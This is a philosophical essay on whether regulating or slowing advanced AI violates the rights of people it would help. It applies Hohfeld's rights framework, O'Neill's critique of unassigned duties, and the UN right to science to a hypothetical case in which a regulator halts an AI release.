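# Who would owe people the benefits of AI: unassigned duties and the claim that restricting AI violates rights

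## The claim that slowing AI violates the rights of those it would help

People who want to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), by law or by agreement among the companies that build it, usually argue that the most capable systems could do grave and perhaps irreversible damage. Opponents usually object that a slowdown would delay cures and economic growth. Some go further and claim that slowing AI violates the rights of the people it would cure or enrich. This claim faces an old difficulty in moral philosophy and human rights law. A right to receive something normally implies that somebody in particular owes it, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that declared rights to goods and services often lack such a party.

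In the summer of 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause. By September several heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. If slowing AI violates rights, then companies that hold back may be violating them, as well as governments that restrain those companies.

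### Who makes the charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives the bluntest version of the claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by AI that someone kept from existing. The second statement goes well beyond the first. Bad weather and slow economies also cause deaths, but murder requires someone who violated a duty to the victim not to kill.

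Later versions of the claim are milder and speak of rights or freedoms. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to the White House that people must have "freedom of intelligence". It meant the freedom to use and benefit from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), protected from autocrats and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". OpenAI thus presented regulation, alongside autocracy, as a threat to this freedom. That August the company's head of policy, Chris Lehane (2025), proposed a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right* and compared AI to electricity and clean water. *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), a column in the Philippine newspaper Manila Bulletin, called for a new human right to capable and safe AI, on the grounds that withholding such a general technology "isn't neutral".

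The right Lehane proposes is narrower than its name suggests, because he denies that it means unmediated access to the most advanced systems and calls it inseparable from a right to safe and trustworthy AI. He also wants people to have AI that keeps improving, so a long halt would fit poorly with part of his proposal. But a regulator who stopped one dangerous system without restricting the free tools could plausibly say she had respected the rest of it.

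In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, had in the early 1600s. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and children died in births they might have survived with it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast this with the three-point seat belt of 1959, which Volvo let other manufacturers copy without royalties. Opponents of a slowdown could use the claim to benefit as the first premise of their argument. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not conclude that slowing AI violates rights, and they think that uses of AI which threaten human rights call for restriction.

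### The argument in steps

Each of these texts supplies a part. Assembled, the argument runs:

1. Everyone has a right to share in scientific progress and its benefits.
2. Advanced AI would bring medical and economic benefits.
3. A restriction that slows AI withholds those benefits from people who would otherwise have had them.
4. Therefore the restriction violates those people's rights.

The conclusion does not follow. Someone can have a right to a thing, and go without it, although no one has broken a duty to her: a harvest fails, say, and the relief convoy sinks. To get from the third step to the fourth, the argument needs a further premise, which its defenders tend to leave unspoken:

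- Missing premise: some particular agent owes those benefits to those people, and the restriction is a breach of that duty or causes one.

Owing people the benefits of AI could mean having a duty to supply them, which would include building the system, using it to study the disease, and getting the resulting drug to the patient. It could also mean having a duty not to obstruct others who would supply them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend an entitlement to be supplied, which they explicitly say goes beyond mere opportunity and freedom from obstruction. Andreessen takes nearly the opposite view. He relies on markets, and quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. On this view nobody owes the patient a cure, and any complaint she has must be that the government obstructed people who would have sold her one.

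A defender of the argument therefore can't simply combine the right from Gabriel and Kasirzadeh with the accusation from Andreessen. A right to receive a cure does not by itself mean that a regulator must let a given company proceed. And a right against obstruction doesn't help a patient if no company chooses to work on her disease.

The argument's second step also has weak points. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh judge that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing human rights, though they think this could change. They also concede that their argument from human rights no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. Their arguments from the luck of birth and the shared stock of human knowledge have no such limit, but are further from anything a treaty recognises. So someone whom AI would cure has a stronger human rights claim than someone whom it would merely make richer, and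 treating the two alike makes the second claim look stronger than it is.

The problem with the third step is the word "withholds". It fits the Chamberlens well because their forceps existed, and in 1813 a visitor to the old family house found three pairs under the floorboards. Nobody yet has an undiscovered cure. Restricting AI may well delay its discovery, which matters a great deal, but whether that delay counts as withholding something from a patient depends on what she already had a claim to.

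### The right to science

The first premise has a basis in law. Article 27(1) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 15(1)(b) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, of 1966, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Lawyers call both "the right to science". The change in wording mattered little, but the Covenant turned a commitment in a declaration into a treaty obligation on states, as Yu (2025) explains in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*.

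Mikel Mancisidor's *The Dawning of a Right* (2021), a chapter in Porsdam and Porsdam Mann's volume on the subject, traces the idea to a speech President Roosevelt gave in January 1941. Roosevelt listed the enjoyment of "the fruits of scientific progress" among the basic things people expect of their political and economic systems. The Canadian jurist John Humphrey put a right to share in the benefits of science into the first draft of the Declaration. A Chinese proposal then widened the phrase to a share in "scientific advancement", and the word "benefits" dropped out. The Cuban delegate got it restored by arguing that not everyone has the talent to help science advance. René Cassin of France, one of the principal drafters, agreed that people who could not play an equal part in scientific progress should still share in its benefits.

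The history supports the charge on this point, because the drafters intended the right for patients as well as for scientists who want to work without interference.

The drafters knew that science could do harm. They wrote soon after Hiroshima, while judges at Nuremberg were trying Nazi doctors. The Soviet delegation wanted the article to require that science serve progress, democracy and international peace. The other delegates voted on the three aims separately and rejected all of them; Eleanor Roosevelt feared that governments would use such language as a pretext for "the enslavement of science". The adopted clause gives the right to "everyone", but it doesn't state a purpose for science or name who must provide its benefits. The Covenant does place obligations on states, but the wording of the right doesn't specify them, and a promise that people shall enjoy the benefits of science does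 not by itself settle how fast any technology must arrive. The UN committee that oversees the Covenant did not publish its interpretation of the right until 2020. Its *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) begins with the benefits of science and, in the next sentence, turns to its risks and the unequal distribution of both.

### A cost, a harm and a wrong

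Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from conflating costs, harms and wrongs. A cost is anything of value that a choice gives up. A harm occurs when someone's act leaves a particular person worse off than she would otherwise have been. A wrong is the breach of a duty that one party has to another. The three often occur together, but they don't have to. A new bakery that takes half the old bakery's customers harms the old baker without wronging him, since nobody owed him those customers. It is also possible to wrong someone without harming them, as when a stranger walks through your garden without permission while you are out and damages nothing.

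Many opponents of a slowdown argue only that it would do harm, not that it would violate rights. One reason Senator Sanders gave for a pause was that a Stanford team had used AI to help synthesise new viruses. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, answers that these viruses attack bacteria, and that they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. Doctors might use them against infections that no longer respond to drugs, and a pause would stop this kind of work. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would scare off investors and turn into a much longer one, and thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

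The costs of delaying AI may be large enough to decide the policy without any appeal to rights, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the best time to launch advanced AI in roughly this way. The claim that a slowdown violates rights is more ambitious. Its appeal is that it gives a patient whom AI would have helped a complaint of her own, whereas a cost argument only counts her losses in the total. People generally think that a government may not override a right just because the overall outcome would be slightly better. But anyone who makes the claim must identify a duty and say who had it.

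This has to be a duty owed to someone in particular, as two everyday cases show. Suppose you promise to drive your neighbour to hospital on Tuesday and don't turn up. She can complain to you or ask for an apology, and if you had rung beforehand, she could have let you off. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone in this way a directed duty, and the person who has it the duty-bearer. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld treated her claim and your duty as the same relation, described from each person's side. Now suppose that you never give blood, though you easily could. Giving would have been good, and perhaps you ought to have done it, but no patient can say that you owed him the blood.

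Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case rests partly on the kind of reason people have to donate blood. They argue that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if we can do it at little cost to ourselves, so a company that could spread the benefits of its technology widely would act wrongly in hoarding them. Even if they are right, this leaves open whether the company wrongs any particular patient. Opponents of slowing AI who show that release would be good, or even best, still have to show that a patient is entitled to demand it.

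### The delay case

To test the argument, suppose a company has developed a new AI system and wants to release it. A regulator in the company's country halts the release for two years because, after testing, there is still a serious chance that the system could cause large-scale damage. Twenty months into the halt, a patient in another country dies of a disease that no existing drug can cure. Researchers might have used the system to find a cure.

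The patient might still have died without the halt, because someone would have had to choose her disease, find a compound, run the trials, manufacture the drug and get it to her hospital, all within twenty months. This weakens the claim that the halt harmed her, but it doesn't settle whether the halt wronged her, since people can wrong victims they could not have named in advance. A drunk driver wrongs whomever he hits because he had a duty to everyone on the road to drive sober. The case is meant to raise the question of whether anyone had a comparable duty to the patient.

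The patient's claim raises the questions of how a right to a cure would bind anyone else, and whether she can hold such a right before anyone has a duty to supply the cure. Her own state is involved because human rights law places duties first on states, and most clearly on the state where a person lives. That state may have failed her in other ways, such as by neglecting its clinics, but it did not halt the AI system. The developer has the system and wants to release it but has never dealt with her, so the question is whether being able to help is enough to create a duty to help. The regulator has no cure to give, but it stops the developer from releasing the system. Her best complaint against the regulator may resemble that of a patient whose surgeon is willing to operate but is held back by force by a third person.

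The charge requires that whoever slowed the system also had clear obligations to the patient. Here, the system was slowed by a foreign agency that never had her in its care, not by the party with the clearest obligations to her.

The fifth party is the public whom the system would put at risk. Its members may also have claims if somebody has a safety duty, which is a duty either not to expose others to serious risk from AI or to protect them when third parties do so. The patient's claim, if she has one, may then conflict with theirs, and it matters whether each claim has a duty-bearer. The patient also shares the public's interest in safety, because she is one of the people the system endangers if it is as dangerous as the regulator fears.

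## How a right to a benefit ties one party to another

The claim that the patient in the delay case had a right to the benefits of AI could mean several things, and on some of these readings nobody wronged her. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations and drew false conclusions by confusing them. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, extended his scheme from law to morality, and it remains the usual starting point for analyzing a claimed right.

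### The eight positions

Hohfeld arranged eight positions in four pairs. One party has the first position in a pair exactly when some other party has the second.

When one party has a claim, another party owes them a duty. An employee's claim to her wages means that her employer has a duty to her to pay them. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner's claim that a neighbour stay off his land is the same thing as the neighbour's duty to him to stay off. Hohfeld thought that only claims were rights in the strict sense.

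A liberty pairs with a no-claim, which is the lack of a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), you may pick up a shell you find on a beach because you have no duty to leave it there. A stranger on the beach has no claim that you leave it, but he may still grab it first. Hohfeld, who called liberties "privileges", imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to stop him. He wrongs none of them by eating the salad, and nobody wrongs him if one of them grips the dish so hard that he can't get at it. Thomson remarks that this is unusual, since anyone who says "help yourself" normally also promises not to interfere, but she agrees that the case is possible. She also points out that a liberty amounts to very little on this definition, since even your left shoe has a great many liberties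 because it has no duties to anyone.

The other two pairs concern changes in people's claims, duties and liberties. A power is the ability to make such a change, and a liability is exposure to one. Suppose a man receives a letter offering him land worth $15,000 for $10,000. He can bind both himself and the seller by posting an acceptance. Hohfeld reckons that this power is worth about $5,000 to him, and the seller has the matching liability. Hohfeld also argues, contrary to a common view, that an innkeeper owes a traveller a room only once the traveller turns up and offers the price. Until then, the traveller has only a power to create that duty. If the law treated an AI company like an innkeeper, the company would owe nothing to a patient who had never applied to it.

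Finally, an immunity pairs with a disability, which is the lack of a power. Your neighbour cannot sell your house. Whatever papers he signs, the house will still be yours, so you have an immunity and he has a disability. A sheriff with a court order to sell the house to pay your debts does have that power, because the court has given it to him.

A claim is worth little without some immunity, meaning some protection against others cancelling it. Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), imagines that Melanie has a legal claim that Luke not punch her, but that Luke can cancel the claim by clenching his fist. She then has no protection, and Kramer concludes that she never really had the claim. Likewise, a patient would not really have a legal claim that a regulator not block a new drug if the regulator could cancel the claim just by ordering the block.

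### Three blanks to fill

Hohfeld's account of claims and duties fits into one sentence, which philosophers call the correlativity thesis:

X has a claim against Y that Y do A if and only if Y owes X a duty to do A.

The words "if and only if" mean that a claim and its corresponding duty each imply the other. In Kramer's example, if John has a claim that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay him £100, and if she owes him that duty, then he has the claim.

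The sentence has three blanks: the holder X, the duty-bearer Y and the act A. Someone who speaks of "a right to AI's benefits" has filled in only the first, usually with "everyone". She hasn't specified who bears the duty, or whether that party must supply the benefits or merely not obstruct them.

The third blank is the easier one to fill. In Thomson's slightly different version of the formula, X has a claim to a state of affairs, and Y has done his duty as long as it comes about, whoever brings it about. The patient could then have a claim against her government that she receive treatment, and the government would have met its duty if a charity treated her first. She doesn't need to know in advance which act will save her. But Thomson says nobody can have a claim "out into the blue", so the claim must still be against some Y.

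Y might be everyone, since some rights hold against everyone. Hohfeld explained how such rights fit a two-party formula in a second article, published in 1917. *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie* (Sreenivasan 2024) examines that article closely. On Hohfeld's view, a landowner's right that the whole world stay off his land is a vast number of separate claims, one against each other person. If one person trespasses, only she has breached a duty, because each of the others owed only to stay off the land themselves and has done so.

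A claim against everyone works well for trespass, because everyone can comply at once by doing nothing, but it works badly for a cure. A bus driver in Lima can easily avoid assaulting a patient, but he can't supply her with a drug that nobody has discovered. Perhaps he owes a small contribution to medical research through his taxes. But that would only give her a claim to a contribution, and she might still not get the drug even if billions of people contributed.

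Sreenivasan gives a harder example of an empty second blank: a child whose father died during the pregnancy and whose mother died in childbirth. People often say that every child has a right to its parents' care, but Sreenivasan argues that this child has no right to parental care unless somebody else has a duty to act as its parent. Many readers will see this as a reason to distrust the formula, since an orphan needs care more than other children do. But the formula doesn't imply that people may abandon the orphan. They may have other duties to the child, perhaps including a duty to find it a parent.

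Still, it would be unfair to require the patient to identify who owes her the duty, because there can be another party even if she doesn't know who it is. Sreenivasan describes a hiker who hears that a landowner is dying and that the man's daughter will inherit the land. By evening, the hiker's phone is dead and he no longer knows which of them owns the land, but he still knows that he must not walk on it. In the same way, a patient could have a claim against some agency without being able to say which one. A critic who denies that she has a claim has to show that nobody owes her the duty, not just that she can't identify who does.

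### Five readings of one phrase

"A right to AI's benefits" can refer to at least five different relations between parties. The table applies each one to the delay case.

| Reading of the right | Party bound | What that party must do | What would count as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the developer supply | The company that built the system | Provide the patient with the system, or with a drug that it helped to find | The company could supply her and refuses |
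| A claim that the state supply | Most plausibly the patient's own state | See that she gets the treatment, for instance by funding research or buying the drug | The state could get her the treatment and fails to |
| A claim that the regulator not block supply | The regulator in the developer's country | Let a willing developer go ahead | The regulator halts the release |
| A liberty to use AI if someone offers it | Nobody | Nothing: the patient merely has no duty to refrain from using it | Nothing could, because a liberty by itself gives nobody a duty to breach |
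| An immunity from certain laws | A legislature or regulator, which lacks the power to make such laws | Nothing: any such law is void | Strictly nothing, because the attempt fails, though officials who enforced the void law could breach other duties |

On the first reading, the halt explains why the developer did not supply the patient, and probably excuses the developer. On the second, her complaint is against her own government. The halt itself breaches a duty owed to her only on the third reading.

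The fourth reading gives her even less. The regulator's order only forbade the company to release the system, so she had a liberty to use it the whole time but no way to exercise that liberty. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spy held in a foreign prison is still free, in this thin sense, to enter a secret building at home because his clearance allows it.

An immunity sounds much stronger, and constitutional rights are often immunities. The US Congress, for example, cannot give citizens a duty to kneel before a cross every day. But the halt changed the duties of the developer, which had been free to release the system and now had to hold it back. A constitutional rule that made the halt void would therefore primarily protect the developer's legal position. The patient's own immunity would protect her against laws that changed her position, such as a law in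 her country making it a crime to consult an AI system about her illness, but the delay case contains no such law.

These readings also differ in practice. In the years before 2018, American patients with advanced illnesses campaigned for a "right to try" drugs that regulators had not yet approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Right to Try* (2018) describes a boy who wanted a drug that its manufacturer was still testing. The regulator could give permission only if the manufacturer agreed, and the manufacturer declined. Other stories blame the regulator, because a company can't market a drug in the United States without its approval. A campaigner could say that the system had kept both kinds of patient from a drug, but the first needed a claim against the company, while the second needed the regulator to stop blocking access. Under the Right to Try Act, which the U.S. Congress passed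 in 2018, a manufacturer faces no liability for deciding not to provide its drug, so a patient in the boy's position would still have gone without it.

### Why the developer's freedom is not the patient's claim

Some opponents of a slowdown begin from the developer's freedom to build. Suppose the developer has a liberty to build and release the system. It then has no duty not to, so nobody, including members of the public who fear the system, has a claim that it hold back. Even if we grant this liberty, which may be too much in a dispute about safety, it gives the patient no claim that the developer build anything.

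She would have such a claim only if the developer had a duty to her to build. A party can be free to do something whether or not it has a duty to do it. Hohfeld's landowner is free to walk on his own land. If he has agreed by contract with someone that he will walk there, he also has a duty to do so, but that duty comes from the contract, not from his freedom to walk there.

Developers also want the freedom not to build, so that they can drop a project that loses money or looks dangerous. That freedom does conflict with the patient's claim, because if she has a claim that the company build the system, the company has a duty to build it and isn't free to drop the project. A defender of free enterprise who wants companies to choose their own projects must therefore give up the first reading in the table, or limit it to companies that have made a promise or accepted public money with conditions.

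The developer's liberty doesn't by itself impose a duty on the regulator either. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, Lord Lindley started from a man's liberty to earn his living and deal with anyone willing to deal with him. He called this liberty a right and inferred that everyone had a general duty not to prevent its exercise. Hohfeld replied that no such duty follows. Whether people ought to have claims against interference is "ultimately a question of justice and policy", and somebody has to argue for each claim on its merits.

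Thomson thinks Hohfeld was unfair to Lindley. She argues that in ordinary English, we say someone is at liberty to do a thing only if others have duties not to stop him in certain ways, such as snatching the plate from his hands. On this view, Lindley was describing a bundle that contained a liberty and several claims. She is probably right about English usage, and Kramer adds that in any working legal system, claims against assault and the like protect most people's ability to use their liberties. The developer's freedom to trade may well be such a bundle, but calling it a liberty in the ordinary sense doesn't settle whether it includes a claim against this sort of halt, which is the question that matters here.

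Another of Lindley's remarks fits the patient's case better. He observed that a person's liberty to deal with others is worthless unless they are at liberty to deal with him, so interfering with them affects him too. Likewise, the patient's freedom to buy a drug is no use to her if the law forbids anyone to sell it, so the halt affects her. But it also affects the company's landlord and investors. If the developer has a claim to be left alone, the halt wrongs the developer. For the halt to wrong the patient too, she needs her own claim that the regulator not block supply.

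### To whom the duty is owed

Suppose now that a law does require the developer to give every public hospital access to its system. The developer might owe this duty to the hospitals, to the ministry that enforces the law, or to the patients. Correlativity means that whoever is owed the duty has the matching claim, but it gives no way to determine who that is.

Kramer shows why a method is needed by imagining a country whose laws give John, a well-paid man, two duties concerning his parents. He must pay each of them at least $5,000 a year, and he must report them to the surveillance agency if they grumble about the government. John plainly owes the first duty to his parents but not the second, although both concern them.

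On the will theory, the holder of a claim is whoever controls the other party's duty. She can cancel the duty or keep it in force. If the other party breaches it, she can sue or let the matter drop, and if she wins, she can insist on the remedy or waive it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the theory's leading defender in the twentieth century, called the right-holder "a small-scale sovereign". The patient therefore has a claim under the hospital law only if it gives her some of this control. If only the ministry can enforce or waive the duty, she has no claim, however much she would benefit from it.

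Critics object that the will theory leaves out people who badly need rights. Infants can't waive or enforce the duties others owe them. Workers usually can't waive the minimum wage, yet most people would say workers have a right to it. A murder victim can't sue, so strict will theorists have to deny that anyone has a claim against being murdered. This last objection applies to the delay case, since the patient is dead by the time anyone could complain on her behalf. Kramer, who raises these objections, admits that they won't persuade a committed will theorist, because each depends on the assumption that the theory's answer is wrong.

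On the interest theory, the holder of a claim is the one whose interests the duty protects. In Kramer's version, a person has the claim if the duty inherently protects some aspect of her situation that is typically good for a being like her, and if she is the sort of being that can have claims. The word "inherently" excludes people who benefit only by luck or indirectly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a wife is desperate for the lottery to pay out on her husband's winning ticket, but the lottery owes the money to him.

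The interest theory is more favorable to the patient's claim, though perhaps less than it first appears. The developer could give every hospital full access, as the law requires, and the patient might be no better off because nobody used the system to study her disease. That makes her look rather like the lottery winner's wife. An interest theorist could reply that wider access gives every patient a better chance of a cure, and that a better chance is already a benefit. The reply has some force, but it would give a claim to almost everyone whom any medical research might one day help. This difficulty doesn't arise if the duty is to give her a finished drug, since nobody could perform that duty without giving her the drug. So on the interest theory, too, whether she has a claim depends a great deal on which act the duty requires.

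Valentini (2017), in *There are no natural rights*, sets a different test. For her, having a right means having the standing to demand that someone do his duty, and being the person who would benefit from that duty is not enough. Her example is an elderly woman who needs help crossing the street. You may well have a duty to help her, and it would be wrong to walk past, but if she ordered you to take her across, you could fairly ask what entitled her to give the order. If Valentini is right, even a company with a clear moral duty to help this very patient might not violate any right of hers by failing to help.

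All three accounts start from a duty that somebody already has, and none of them creates a new one. They differ over who, if anyone, can claim performance of that duty.

### What the formula leaves open

Correlativity is a thesis about the form of rights, so we can't learn from Hohfeld's formula whether any patient has a claim to the benefits of AI, or how much such a claim would weigh against the safety of others. People who accept the formula disagree widely about which rights exist. Valentini agrees that rights correlate with duties but denies that anyone has moral rights without social or legal norms to support them, though she thinks people have many duties even without such norms. Others who accept correlativity believe that people have rights to food and medicine under any government or none.

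The formula is also partly a matter of definition. As Thomson notes, Hohfeld picked out rights in the strict sense as those that have matching duties. She leaves open that there are other kinds of rights, including some that a person has against nobody in particular. A defender of a right to AI's benefits could say that it is one of those, and would then not have to say who bears the duty. But the defender would have to show how the right gives a regulator a duty before charging the regulator with violating it.

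In the strict sense, the patient had a claim only if some party owed her a matching duty. Anyone certain that she had a claim must therefore conclude that there was such a party, and can look for it. O'Neill reasons in the other direction about declared rights to goods and services, concluding that there is no claim when no party can be found that owes the duty.

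## O'Neill's argument that a right to goods needs an assigned provider

Philosophers discussed rights with no duty-bearer well before O'Neill criticised such rights. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, wrote about "manifesto writers", who treat every basic human need as a right, whether or not anybody can meet it. His example was the Universal Declaration's right to "periodic holidays with pay", which is supposed to cover even people in countries with hardly any industry. Feinberg thought that where goods are that scarce, there may be no particular person with a duty to supply them. He preferred to say that people in need have a claim but not yet a right.

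Feinberg used "claim" here in a weaker sense than Hohfeld did. Having such a claim is like having enough evidence to bring a case to court. It entitles you to a hearing, but you may still lose. A right is a valid claim, and it gives somebody else a duty.

Still, Feinberg admitted to "a certain sympathy" with the manifesto writers. He was willing to speak of rights in a special "manifesto sense", in which nobody need have the matching duty. He thought that anyone with an unmet need has a kind of claim against the world, even if it is against no one in particular. He called such claims "permanent possibilities of rights", meaning that they can grow into rights. People who speak as if they were already rights are exaggerating, but Feinberg forgave them because they are urging governments to let those needs guide policy now.

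On Feinberg's view, the needs of the patient in the delay case at least deserved consideration. A regulator who ordered the halt without considering the sick would have ignored that claim, while one who weighed their needs and ordered the halt anyway would not. Feinberg even allowed that needs can be claims on people who don't exist yet. That fits an undiscovered cure fairly well, since the researchers who will find it may still be at school. But nobody can violate a right in the manifesto sense, so even Feinberg, the philosopher most sympathetic to manifesto rights, doesn't support the accusation that a regulator violated one.

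O'Neill, a Cambridge philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, used the phrase "manifesto rights" as a criticism. In a passage from *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) that Sen quotes in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), she complains that much writing about rights "heedlessly proclaims" universal rights to goods and services without connecting the people who hold them to anyone obliged to provide the goods and services. Defenders of these rights often reply that governments can institutionalise them by creating the necessary offices, budgets and rules. O'Neill agrees, but says the rights "must be institutionalized: if they are not there is no right".

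### Why somebody has to be assigned

The best-known version of her argument is in *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005). It has four steps:

1. A right to liberty, such as the right not to be tortured, binds everyone. Whoever tortures someone violates it, and we can name the violator without waiting for a government to assign any duties.
2. A right to goods or services, such as food or medicine, doesn't bind everyone to supply them. It binds somebody only after a law or an institution has allocated the job.
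3. Until then, when the goods fail to arrive, nobody can say who violated the right.
4. A right that binds nobody is an aspiration, and people who go without what it promises have no one to accuse.

The third step faces the allocation problem. Rettig (2022), in *Defending the “claimability objection” from non-conventional arguments*, reduces the reasoning to two premises. A person has a right only if it is clear enough against whom she can claim it, and this is systematically unclear for goods such as food and housing.

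The bus driver in Lima could avoid harming everyone else but couldn't cure them all. *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* (Collins 2016) argues that larger parties face the same limit. No company or government can supply medicine to every human who needs it, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If each party owes medicine only to some people, such as its own relatives, then people whose relatives are dead or penniless have no claim on anyone. If each party must instead help somebody but may choose whom, a donor who sends malaria drugs to one village has done her duty, and a sick man in the next village can't say that she owed the drugs to him.

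Philosophers call the donor's duty an imperfect duty, meaning that she may choose whom to help, how and how much. An AI developer with a limited number of biologists and computers would have the same discretion. If it had such a duty and chose to work on malaria, it would not wrong the patient in the delay case by neglecting her disease. The patient would have a claim only if somebody had assigned the developer, or some other party, the duty to help her.

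The contrast between rights to liberty and rights to goods is easy to overstate, because a right against torture protects people little without police and courts, which cost money. O'Neill (2020) accepts this in *‘What Ought We Do?’ And Other Questions*, where she writes that duties to enforce and protect liberty rights need particular agents to carry them out, just as duties to supply food do. If a militia tortures a prisoner in a country without police, nobody can say which officer failed to rescue him, but he can still accuse the torturer. O'Neill's argument depends on the difference between this case and that of a family left hungry by a poor harvest, who may have nobody to accuse.

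The concession also affects the public in the delay case. If people have a right not to be put in serious danger, they can name the company that endangers them, but somebody has to set up the agency that protects them from it.

O'Neill's argument applies only to rights to be supplied with something. The patient might instead have a right that the regulator not block a willing developer. That would resemble a right to liberty, and the violator would be easy to identify, since the regulator signed the order. O'Neill gives no reason to reject this version of the complaint. Its defenders still have to show that the regulator had a duty not to block the developer, but they don't first have to establish who had a duty to supply the patient.

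### Who would be the physician

O'Neill takes an example from Edmund Burke, who asked in 1790 what use there was in discussing a man's abstract right to food or medicine. He thought anyone who wanted to obtain them should call in the farmer and the physician rather than the professor of metaphysics.

It is harder to identify who would owe a patient a treatment developed with AI. The developer of a general AI system is more like a maker of ploughs than a farmer, because turning its system into a treatment would also take a laboratory, a drug company, a hospital and a health ministry. Some of these may already have duties to the patient. In a country with a public health service, her hospital has to treat her once it admits her, and the ministry may have to pay for approved drugs. But usually nobody has been assigned the duty to discover a drug for her disease, which is the part AI was supposed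 to play.

It is also unclear how much the provider would have to supply. O'Neill remarks that a "right to health" does not settle which medical intervention somebody must provide, or who must provide it to whom. Similarly, a share in the benefits of AI could mean anything from a free chatbot account to a year of expert work on the patient's disease with thousands of computers. Without knowing which of these she has a right to, nobody can say whether a company that gives her only the chatbot has violated that right.

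A legislature could assign the duty to provide AI's benefits. Suppose it required every large AI company to devote two percent of its computing power to diseases that drug companies neglect. A company that devoted only one percent would plainly be in breach, but its duty would come from that law and would not have existed before it. A patient with a neglected disease might also get nothing, because the company could spend the whole two percent on other neglected diseases.

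The drug also didn't exist on the day the halt began, so if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, nobody had a duty to give it to her then. Someone might have had a duty to look for it. Collins makes a similar distinction for goods that no party can secure alone. A party may have a duty to try to secure them, or to try to coordinate with others, without having a duty to ensure that people get them. A laboratory could search for twenty months and find nothing, and the patient might have no complaint against it.

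So a right to the benefits of AI is most definite for benefits that already exist. If a hospital owns a program that can read a patient's scan, the hospital can have a duty to run it. The right is least definite for future cures, which opponents of a slowdown talk about most. In the delay case, the AI system did exist, so a defender could say the patient had a right that researchers be allowed to use it. But the allocation problem would remain, because somebody would still have had to assign researchers to her disease.

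O'Neill says that when the holders of a right are also unidentified, as with future generations, the right is "doubly" indeterminate until institutions specify both who has the duties and who has the rights. People whom a halted AI system would have cured are in a similar position. When the halt begins, some of them aren't ill yet, and nobody knows which diseases the system would have helped with.

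The drunk driver couldn't name his victims in advance either, but he could have fulfilled his duty to everyone on the road at once by staying sober. A laboratory can't study every disease at once, so somebody has to choose which patients it will try to help.

### A dilemma about treaties

In the 2005 article, O'Neill poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks governments solved the allocation problem in 1966 by adopting a Covenant that assigns duties to states.

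If a government acquires the duty by ratifying the Covenant, the matching right holds only against governments that have ratified it. It is then a special right, like a right under a contract, and people don't have it simply because they are human. O'Neill (2017), in *Justice without Ethics*, notes that this leaves the inhabitants of countries that never ratified the Covenant "in limbo". The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. If an American agency had ordered the halt, the patient could not have used the Covenant to accuse it of violating her right.

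Now suppose that people had the right before any government signed a treaty. By correlativity, somebody must already have had the matching duty, so the treaty may have put that duty in writing but didn't create it. A defender of the right then faces the allocation problem again, because they have to say who owed a sick person the benefits of science in, say, 1940.

Many lawyers would be content with the first option. A patient whose own government has ratified the Covenant has a real legal right against that government, even if people elsewhere lack one. But this won't satisfy those who say that slowing AI violates rights, because they usually accuse anyone who holds the technology back, including governments outside the treaty and companies, which can't sign it. O'Neill also points out that appeals to a treaty can only convince those who already accept its authority.

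### Duties to assign duties

Article 2 of the Covenant commits a government that ratifies it to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards "achieving progressively" the full realisation of the rights. This does not promise anyone a particular medicine. O'Neill reads it as a second-order duty, which is a duty to see that others are assigned first-order duties and carry them out. A first-order duty is a duty to respect or supply what the right is a right to. For example, a nurse who must give a patient an injection has a first-order duty, while the ministry that must make sure there are nurses, and that they do their work, has a second-order duty. On O'Neill's reading, the people who would hold the first-order duties may not exist yet, because the government may still have to set up the institutions.

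O'Neill counts this as progress. The 1948 Declaration referred variously to states, nations, countries and peoples, and she doubts that a people or a nation can make decisions and carry out complex duties. The Covenants at least named parties that can act, which partly answered the charge that human rights were only manifesto rights.

In the delay case, a second-order duty gives the patient her clearest complaint so far. If her government ratified the Covenant and could have made someone responsible for research or treatment for people like her, but never did, it failed in its duty to build a system that would serve her. She can make this complaint even though nobody yet owed her the cure. Whether her government failed depends on what it could afford and what else it had to provide. However, the complaint is about her own government's years of neglect and doesn't apply to the foreign regulator's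 order.

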